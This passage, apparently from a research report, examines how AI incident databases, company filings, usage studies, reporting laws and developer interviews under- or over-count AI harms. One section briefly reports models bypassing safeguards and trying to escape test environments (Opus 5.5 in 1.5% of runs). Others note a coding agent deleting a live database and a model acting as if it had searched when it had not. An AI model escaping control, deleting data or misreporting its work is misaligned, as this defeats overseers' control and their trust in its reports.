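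### What companies report about themselves

Companies know more about their own systems than journalists do, so their reports might fill some of these gaps. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publicly disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

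Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these disclosures match the incident record. They collected 9,001 incidents dated from 2016 to September 2026 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models assigned each incident, and each passage about AI risk, to one of the 24 risk types in MIT's domain taxonomy. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the same type of risk.

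| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed no risk of that type, either beforehand or in its next filing. Disclosure varied widely with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power.

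The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used MIT's seven broad domains instead of the 24 types, the share of social system harms with no disclosure fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. That leaves a much smaller gap between the two. The broad domains probably overstate disclosure, because a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate then counts as disclosing harm to the whole information ecosystem.

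Even the 67% figure is generous to companies. The researchers checked 94 of the cases in which the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In almost half, the best matching passage was only a general statement. For an incident in which Microsoft's Bing Chat made things up, the best match was the statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed."

As companies' disclosures became broader, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most companies added AI risks at about the same time, following the release of ChatGPT, and their own failures had little to do with it. Only 6% of first disclosures of a risk type came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings.

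Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked the stricter question of whether an investor could identify the particular event. Of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to US-listed companies. Another 398 named only generic or individual actors, 400 involved organisations they could not identify with enough confidence, and 243 involved private companies. They then searched each listed company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

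In their filings, companies described the specific incident in four cases (1.3%) and only a legal consequence of it in three more. In 278 cases, the filings contained general language about the same class of technology or harm, but only 84 matched both. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing related in the other 22.

One study finds a disclosure for half of the incidents and the other for hardly any because they measured different things. A company that warns investors about car crashes in general has disclosed the risk type of every crash, but it may not have mentioned any particular crash. The studies found similar rates of companies reporting the event itself, 1.7% and 1.3%, despite using different samples.

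The few incidents that companies described mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. None of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content appeared in a filing, nor did any of its 57 errors by generative AI. Seven disclosed cases are too few to show whether companies are more likely to report severe harms.

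The companies did not necessarily break the law, because an incident can be serious for its victims and still be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. Adding securities filings to press reports would do little to correct the bias, because both sources favour harms that lead to lawsuits or large costs. Both studies also began with incidents already in the public databases, so neither can show how many failures appear in no public source.

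### Records that overstate what happened

Other errors add records that should not be there, the simplest being duplicates. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from the three databases, they instructed the language model to keep two records apart if it was unsure whether they described the same event. They reasoned that leaving a duplicate was better than erasing an incident through a wrong merge. This is sensible, but it means their 9,001 incidents probably include some duplicates.

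Composite stories are harder to deal with. A newspaper's round-up of the year's deepfake scams may describe a dozen events and add no new one. Allmendinger and colleagues' rules keep such articles separate from the events they mention, which prevents the model from merging a dozen scams into one, but the round-up may still be counted as a separate incident. The opposite error occurs when software combines unrelated events, as in the AIM entry that joined a British security test to real intrusions in Canada.

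Researchers' tests also enter the databases, even though the AIID's rules exclude failures that occur only in testing. One AIID record concerns a study of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Allmendinger and colleagues list the Stanford researchers who ran the test as the deployers. The study is good evidence that these products worked worse for Black customers, who presumably had trouble with them every day. But the record's date, 23 March 2020, does not refer to any particular failure a customer experienced. Counting the study as one incident treats a measurement of a widespread problem as a single event.

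Finally, some records connect an incident to the wrong company, or to AI without much evidence. In the Amazon warehouse case, official investigators blamed "an automated machine", which may or may not have used AI. Chincholikar and Chawla found that in 14 of their 307 incidents the company had only hosted somebody else's content or use of AI, and in another eight the company was only mentioned, sometimes as the victim. One incident assigned to UnitedHealth happened before UnitedHealth bought the company involved.

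These mistakes barely changed Chincholikar and Chawla's main result, because almost no incidents appeared in filings. The mistakes would matter much more in a ranking of companies. Tesla had 36 incidents in the sample and Microsoft had 35, but Microsoft was merely mentioned in five of its incidents. Removing those leaves it with 30.

### Which conclusions survive

Incident records can establish that a kind of failure happens, no matter how many cases reporting bias leaves out. One well-documented case of a lawyer filing invented citations is enough to prove that this can happen. The main risk is including a false case, which researchers can address by checking the sources. Once they remove duplicates and doubtful cases, the number of remaining records is also a minimum for how many times the failure has occurred.

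Knowing the direction of a bias can strengthen a conclusion. If a collection favours dramatic events but still contains many cases of people quietly relying too much on AI, overreliance probably makes up a larger share of actual incidents than of recorded ones.

A failure's absence from a database is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, especially if the harm would be slow, private or hard to trace to AI. Changes in recorded incidents over time are also unreliable evidence of real-world trends unless the researcher knows how reporters' interests and the editors' workload changed over the same period.

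Incident records do not show what share of all failures belongs to each kind. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of 499 reported incidents with generative AI, or about 40%. Its share of all failures could be far lower if most hallucinations harm people who never tell anyone, and we can't correct the figure without knowing what fraction of each kind gets reported. Even a complete list of failures would not show how risky a system is to use, because that also depends on how often people use it without coming to harm.

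## From incident counts to rates of harm

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely the database is to record each harm:

$$R = E \times h \times p$$

Here $R$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is the exposure (the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened), $h$ is the harm per exposure, and $p$ is the chance that the database records a given harm. Someone choosing a chatbot, or a regulator checking whether its developer has made it safer, mostly wants to know $h$. Incident databases provide only $R$, which can move in the opposite direction from $h$.

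The table gives invented numbers for a chatbot that sometimes offers dangerous medical advice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same press interest | Year 2, more press interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 conversations | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the database records a harm | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 | 60 |
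| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In year 2 the chatbot is half as dangerous per conversation, but people use it four times as much. If press interest stays the same, the number of recorded incidents doubles. A researcher who knows the number of conversations can correct for this, because incidents per million conversations fall from 10 to 5, just as the true rate halves. The correction works even though the database misses 99% of the harms, as this comparison of the two years shows:

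$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

If the database misses the same share of harms each year, the last fraction equals 1 and has no effect. If reporters become more interested and the database records 3% of harms instead of 1%, the fraction equals 3, and the chatbot appears to have become 50% more dangerous.

The average chance that a harm is recorded can change even if reporters cover each kind of harm at the same rate as before. Suppose newspapers cover 10% of deaths and 0.1% of minor injuries every year. If deaths come to make up more of the total, a larger share of all harms will reach the database.

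### Asking a question that has a denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to estimate harm and exposure separately. They borrow from epidemiology, which often has to study diseases with incomplete reports and an unknown number of people at risk. Analysts start by writing a question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT for short). The researchers' main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

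- **Subject:** conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the system encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year

This wording specifies what to count and what to divide it by. A question about suicides among teenagers who use chatbots would be just as reasonable, but it would need different data and could have a different answer.

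The analysts then estimate harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence they can find. Tier 1 evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. At tier 2, they combine several partial sources, and at tier 3, they ask experts for a plausible range. At tier 4, they abstain because the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. Incident databases supply a minimum for the harm estimate. The analysts' confidence in the result is no higher than their confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

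Finally, they classify the trend:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the direction of one of the trends can't be established. The labels don't describe the size of a problem. A "mitigating" harm can be very large, and it can still be growing if use grows faster than safety improves.

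### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AIID for incidents that matched their question. It found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their rule is to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, so these counts can't establish even the direction of a trend.

The 12 incidents are also a mixed group. Six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three are safety tests, and three are broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The model's estimate for all 12 is between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the broader stories.

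The OECD's AIM appeared to show an even steeper rise, from 8 matches to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and broader stories, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the totals from usage data, in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in missing months by assuming steady growth.
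2. About 18% of these users were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to every chatbot in both years.
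4. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

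On these estimates, harmful conversations increased by two-thirds while the harmful share nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend as "mitigating".

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how reporting changed. The AIID's individual cases and exposure both tripled, with cases rising from 2 to 6. If the harmful share fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, the chance of recording a case must have risen about 1.8 times. Lawsuits and press interest make that believable, but the case counts are very small, and a recorded suicide is a different kind of event from a bad response.

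### How far to trust the result

The researchers give "mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within roughly those ranges. These factors are rough judgements, so the probabilities are not accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

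The 58.6% also differs from the probability that the harmful share fell. With these inputs, the share falls in about 82% of random draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and divides the result, a little under 70%, among the definite labels. It assigns the remaining probability to "unclassifiable" as a penalty for doubt about the direction.

A more serious problem is that the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the percentages in step 4. When the researchers divide harm by exposure, the 0.15% cancels out, and the user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the three percentages from OpenAI's tests. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although an error in the number of users would change both.

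OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its standard is also stricter than needed to measure harm, since a sympathetic reply that discouraged suicide but didn't suggest a helpline might not fully comply. The true harmful shares are probably far below 60% and 33%, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably far too high.

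The trend could still be right if failures in tests and in ordinary use fell in proportion. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced non-compliant responses in real traffic by 65%, which is proportionally close to the fall from 20% to 8% in step 4. But OpenAI gave no real-traffic figure for the larger fall from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. Using the clinicians' figure for the last three months of 2025 would put that year's harmful share between 40% and 50%, which is still an improvement on 60% but a much smaller one than a fall to 8%.

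The exposure estimate assumes that distressed people were the same fraction of users in both years, because OpenAI published the 0.15% figure only once, in October 2025. If distressed people took up chatbots later than others did, exposure more than tripled. A second measurement would help, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements on tests without updating the figure. OpenAI has also warned that changes in its methods may make later measurements hard to compare with earlier ones.

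### One company's figures for every chatbot

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they used ChatGPT to represent all chatbots, and that this became riskier as ChatGPT's market share fell. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the best-known suicide cases, and its personas tend to agree with users.

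Tests confirm that chatbots differ in how often they reinforce delusions or mania. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models from eight developers. In results published in August 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

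Even for one model, the failure rate depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. It responded appropriately in 36% of cases when it had to continue real conversations in which older models had sometimes responded badly. An analyst could therefore estimate its rate of harmful responses at 3%, 44% or 64%. Anthropic does not say how many of its users have such conversations, so nobody can repeat the ChatGPT calculation for Claude.

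Better data on other chatbots would probably change the size of the improvement more than its direction. If those chatbots had the same 60% failure rate as ChatGPT in 2024 and did not improve at all, the overall harmful share for 2025 would be a little over 40%, still well below 60%. But the average across all users could easily improve while the problem worsens among teenagers who talk to personas.

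### Why attacks and scams defeated the method

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how often AI-enabled cyberattacks lead to data breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees. They could not establish the trend in either harm or exposure.

To measure harm, they used reports from the telecoms company Verizon, which recorded 117 breaches at such firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. But breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and Verizon did not know the size of the firm in most of these cases, so breaches at large firms may have risen or fallen. No source identified which attacks used AI, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated ones did.

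Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it includes every failed attack. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and firms usually deal with unsuccessful ones internally. In Verizon's data, breaches made up 87% of incidents at large financial firms in the first year and 96% in the second. It's much more likely that the failed attacks never reached Verizon than that almost every attack succeeded.

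The researchers had similar trouble with investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but these figures cover every kind of investment fraud. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but that was the first year for which the FBI reported on AI separately, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

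To learn whether people were getting better at spotting these scams, the researchers needed to know how many were attempted. They found only loosely related figures from security companies, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres. They thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but could not show it.

They could have divided the number of victims by the number of Americans online, which has hardly changed since 2023. That would give the risk per resident, which would help a government plan its response. But it would not show whether a population has more victims because its people fall for scams more often or because criminals target them more often.

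Exposure can be unknown even when nobody is hiding it. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests a year from 2022 to 2024 that followed a false facial recognition match. State and local police run most facial recognition searches, but nobody systematically counts the searches, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify that trend either.

### Crashes per mile

Data on driverless cars are much better. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while the automated system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. These include crashes in which an airbag inflates, a tow truck removes a vehicle or someone goes to hospital. Journalists' interest therefore has little effect on whether a crash enters the data.

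Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating" with a probability of 91%.

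Unlike the crash counts, the mileage figures do not come from official reports. For 2025, the researchers started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and estimated that it accounted for 58.5% of all driverless miles. This is the average of its 49% share of miles up to May 2025 and its 68% share of crash reports. A share of crashes is a poor guide to a share of miles, because a safer operator would have fewer crashes over the same distance. However, the crash rate fell whether the calculation uses 49% (about 4.4 crashes per million miles) or 68% (about 7.5).

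A falling rate doesn't show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. That claim requires a comparison with people driving on similar roads, using the same definition of a crash for both. The companies may also have moved into easier or harder areas between the two years.

### Usage data from AI companies

A chatbot company has records of its conversations, so it doesn't have to estimate how much its product is used. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe problem was a severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in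 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

No collection of news reports could produce these figures. They measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did after the conversation. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. People have little reason to complain about a conversation they liked, so these cases are unlikely to become incident reports.

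In a different sample, made up of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They caution that the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed, in which case $p$ would have changed within the company's own data.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, mainly to test whether OpenAI could predict their rates before a release. In one kind, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Few users would notice this, and it would be unlikely to make the news. It happened in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4.

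The study leaves out OpenAI's business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and anyone who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Its main rates are therefore weak evidence about incidents like the one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model was released. Someone comparing the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model. Samples of conversations can also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, but newspapers may well report it.

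Outsiders can get some usage data without a company's help. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), people in four Global South countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria, donated their ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers judged the advice without considering what users had revealed about themselves elsewhere, the share they rated high-risk rose in all four countries over three years of ChatGPT upgrades. That share then fell in India and Nigeria with the newest model, but the samples were small.

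This finding and the improvement in the self-harm estimates can both be true, since a company's chatbot can become safer on suicide while becoming more willing to give risky advice about medicines. The donors were online crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male, so the rates don't describe those countries as a whole.

### What the new reporting laws will add

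Mandatory reports worked well for driverless cars, and several laws now require them for other AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe the legal definitions, which are narrower than those the public databases use.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | December 2027 or August 2028 |
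| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

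The European dates are later than the EU first planned because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The start dates for the two state laws and New York's 72-hour deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A separate part of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

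Researchers will probably see very little of this material. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of the three laws requires anyone to make the reports public. In Europe, different reports will go to different national and EU bodies, which have no duty to combine them.

The state laws also cover only a few large developers and very severe events. Neither law would apply to the company behind the false gun alert at Kenwood High School. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot seems to fall outside all four of California's categories, unless it was part of a much larger catastrophe. The EU's definition is broader but leaves out near misses. California's does include one kind of event that need not harm anyone, the deception of a developer.

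### Incidents logged inside AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its models (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). These disclosures were its first under a new reporting framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources described models bypassing safeguards or trying to leave a restricted test environment. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues' public registry of agent incidents had 487 records that month, covering almost five years.

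The internal total mixes real use with tests, including some in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had no known consequences outside the companies, so it is not a count of hidden harms. The AIID's editors would reject a large share of the incidents.

The number of runs matters here too, because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the overall rate, because the companies have not published the total number of runs or said how many of the incidents happened in real use.

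## How interviews, surveys and risk documents compare with incidents

AI companies see many failures that the news never reports, and they publish few of them. Researchers can still ask the people who build and use AI systems what goes wrong, or read what developers write about the risks of their own models. Several studies compare these accounts with incident records, and the two often differ on which problems are most common. How to interpret a difference depends a good deal on how the researchers gathered the accounts.

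### How an interview study works

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied programmers who build software on other people's AI models. They usually start with a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a large body of general data. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

The researchers looked for participants on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They listed 868 suitable users and wrote to 667 of them. Seventeen agreed to an interview and 13 turned up. The researchers found five more people through their own contacts. Two of the 18 interviews produced nothing useful, leaving 16.

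Each interview lasted about an hour and was semi-structured, so the interviewer could depart from the prepared questions. The questions followed the stages of a project in order, from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. At each stage, the interviewer asked what worried the developers, what they did about it and what made that difficult.

The researchers then used thematic coding, attaching short labels to passages in the transcripts and grouping similar labels into subthemes and broader themes. Remarks about racist answers and violent images, for example, would both belong to the subtheme of harmful, biased or inappropriate output. The coding produced 29 labels for concerns, 100 for practices and 55 for challenges.

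Interviewers often stop recruiting at saturation, the point when further interviews add no new subthemes. Gao and colleagues reached it after the 13th interview. More interviews with similar people would probably have added little, but the list of concerns may still be incomplete, since the people the software is used on might have raised quite different ones.

The researchers then turned the subthemes into survey questions and recruited 130 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rejected 44, mostly for lack of experience or for descriptions of past projects that weren't credible. The other 86 rated how important it was to deal with each concern.

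### What people can tell a researcher

One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees was developing speech recognition for children in rural areas. The developer worked with local organisations to collect recordings of more accents and trained the model on them. If this worked, it prevented failures that children might have complained about or reporters might have covered.

Interviews can even cover products that nobody built, which don't appear in incident databases. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 people who had worked on privacy in consumer AI products. One software engineer said their team had dropped an idea that involved reusing personal data without consent, because "our morals won't let us do this".

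Interviewees can also explain why they neglect a problem. A technical lead told Lee and colleagues that employees who handle privacy properly finish less work and get promoted more slowly. A reporter covering misused data might blame carelessness and would be unlikely to learn about the promotion rules.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with interviews, also describes routines that keep failures small. It reports that teams running AI agents still struggle to make them reliable, so they restrict what the agents may do. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Others test an agent's changes in an isolated copy first, or let only their own employees use the agent, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert can step in. The Replit agent that deleted a live database made the news partly because it lacked an effective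 limit of this kind.

Interviewees also describe near misses. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees listed the safety problems "we have faced", including a critical bug introduced into the system by copying code from a language model. Outsiders would normally hear about such a bug only if it caused public damage.

### What distorts their answers

Only 2.55% of the Hugging Face users whom Gao and colleagues contacted agreed to talk. People who spend an hour discussing AI safety with a stranger probably care about it more than those who ignore the email. Lee and colleagues accepted only people with experience of privacy work and found most of them through social media and alumni networks. They admit that this may have favoured people unusually aware of privacy. Since their main finding was that awareness was low, such a bias would make that finding more convincing.

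Incident reports can influence who gets interviewed. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners. The researchers found some of them by searching for news stories about biased products and contacting the teams responsible. This is a sensible way to find people with relevant experience, but if those interviews and an incident database both show that bias is a serious problem, they agree partly because they drew on the same news stories.

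Employers limit what participants can say. Lee and colleagues sent their questions in advance, partly so that participants could prepare answers that revealed no company secrets, and they can't name the companies. They also point out that a company gains little from openness, because bad privacy practices can cause a scandal while good ones get hardly any attention.

Memory is another weakness, since a developer looking back on a two-year project may remember a dramatic failure but forget many routine ones. Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep a particular product in mind, which should help somewhat, but nobody checked the answers against company records.

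Finally, most people want to look responsible. Respondents in Gao and colleagues' survey gave all eight concerns an average importance between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5, but people can call a problem important without doing anything about it. Their answers about behaviour were less flattering, and 12.8% said they never collected users' feedback about AI failures. Even these answers may be too favourable. The interviewers asked about concerns before practices, to tie the practices to real projects, but someone who has just called data leaks a serious worry may be reluctant to admit doing nothing about them.

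Participants may also want to please the researcher. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk professionals while designing their method for estimating trends in harm, and reported enthusiasm for the idea in every sector. This is encouraging, but the interviewees may have been reluctant to criticize the project to the people designing it.

### The same categories for developers and incidents

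Gao and colleagues then coded the 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, using the eight concerns from their interviews. Two researchers practised on two batches of 50 and reached a kappa of 0.71, which is good agreement for a task that often involves guessing at causes. They coded the rest separately and settled disagreements as they went.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (1–5) | Incidents (of 874) |
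|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 81.3% | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Reliability and robustness | 50.0% | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Data leakage from the model | 50.0% | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | 43.8% | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 37.5% | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Pre-training data | 31.3% | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 31.3% | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Data management | 25.0% | 4.35 | 3.1% |

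The match on reliability, 50.0% against 50.3%, is mostly luck. Counting one more of the 16 interviewees would have raised the first figure to 56%. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of developers, the result would be compatible with a true share from about 25% to 75%.

"Reliability" also means different things in the two columns. Most interviewees worked on language software, and for them it included hallucinations, while a typical reliability incident is a self-driving car running a red light. Safety-critical systems account for about 20% of the incidents but only 12.5% of the interviewees' projects and 9.3% of the survey respondents' projects.

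The order of concerns in the survey is almost the reverse of their order in the incident counts. The three concerns respondents rated lowest are the three most common among the incidents, and the three they rated highest are among the four rarest. The ratings differ by only about a third of a point, so the order could easily change in another survey. Still, these developers clearly weren't rating problems by how often they appear in the news.

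### Misplaced worry, prevention or invisible harm

Half the interviewees worried about models leaking private data, but only 18 of the 874 incidents involved such leaks. Developers may worry too much, or their worry may lead them to prevent most leaks. The interviewees described masking customers' details before training, storing data on their own premises and filtering private information out of a model's answers. In the survey, more than 80% of respondents said security practices were a regular or priority task.

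A third possibility is that leaks go unreported. A person whose address turns up in a stranger's chat will probably never find out, and the stranger may not realise that the address is real. The database also excludes leaks caused by ordinary access-control failures, which lowers the count.

The figures in the table fit all three explanations, so telling them apart would take other evidence. Invisible harm seems likely to explain much of the gap, because leaks, like many other unrecorded harms, are private and hard to trace. Researchers could test models for memorised private data, or ask companies how many leaks their filters stopped last year. A high number would suggest that prevention explains much of the gap, while the worry would look excessive if the filters stopped few leaks and the tests found nothing.

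The gap for pre-training data (31.3% against 0.5%) is simpler to explain, because bad training data is a cause of failures and reporters seldom learn the cause. If a model learns a prejudice from its training data and then insults somebody, the reporter describes the insult and the coder chooses "harmful output". Some of the 283 incidents under that label may well have started with the data. The 0.5% therefore measures how often reports identify pre-training data as a problem, and it greatly understates how often the data is one.

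Gao and colleagues also conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse, because fewer interviewees raised it and irresponsible use got the lowest rating in the survey. This conclusion is less convincing, because the share of interviewees who mentioned irresponsible use was slightly higher than its share of incidents, and 81% of survey respondents called it very or extremely important. The answers about practices are better evidence. On a four-point scale of how regularly they test for failures, respondents averaged 3.22 for problems with the model's behaviour and 2.94 for misuse. The gap could reflect neglect, but testing a model's answers is also much easier than predicting what a stranger will do with them.

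The researchers also suggest that the many failures in the database cast doubt on developers' testing. However, they acknowledge that the people they interviewed did not necessarily build the systems that failed. Developers who test carefully may work at different companies from those that made the failed products.

### What the interview categories left out

All eight categories came from the interviews, so the researchers could use the incidents to measure how common each concern was, but not to add a ninth category. When an interviewee raised indirect harms, such as carbon emissions, the interviewer steered the conversation back to concrete technical failures. As a result, the coding began without separate labels for those harms or for any that no developer had mentioned.

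A coder could mark the false gun alert at Kenwood High School as a reliability failure but would have no category for the missed cancellation notice.

Researchers could reverse the procedure by creating categories from the incidents, then asking developers which ones they recognise. This would show blind spots that Gao and colleagues' design can't reveal, but it would miss failures that developers catch early. Doing both would be best, but would roughly double the work.

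### Two studies of AI privacy

Two earlier studies began with a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, before modern AI, so their categories did not come from the interviews or the incidents. One is the interview study with 35 practitioners. The other, *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023), analysed 321 incidents from the AIAAIC repository.

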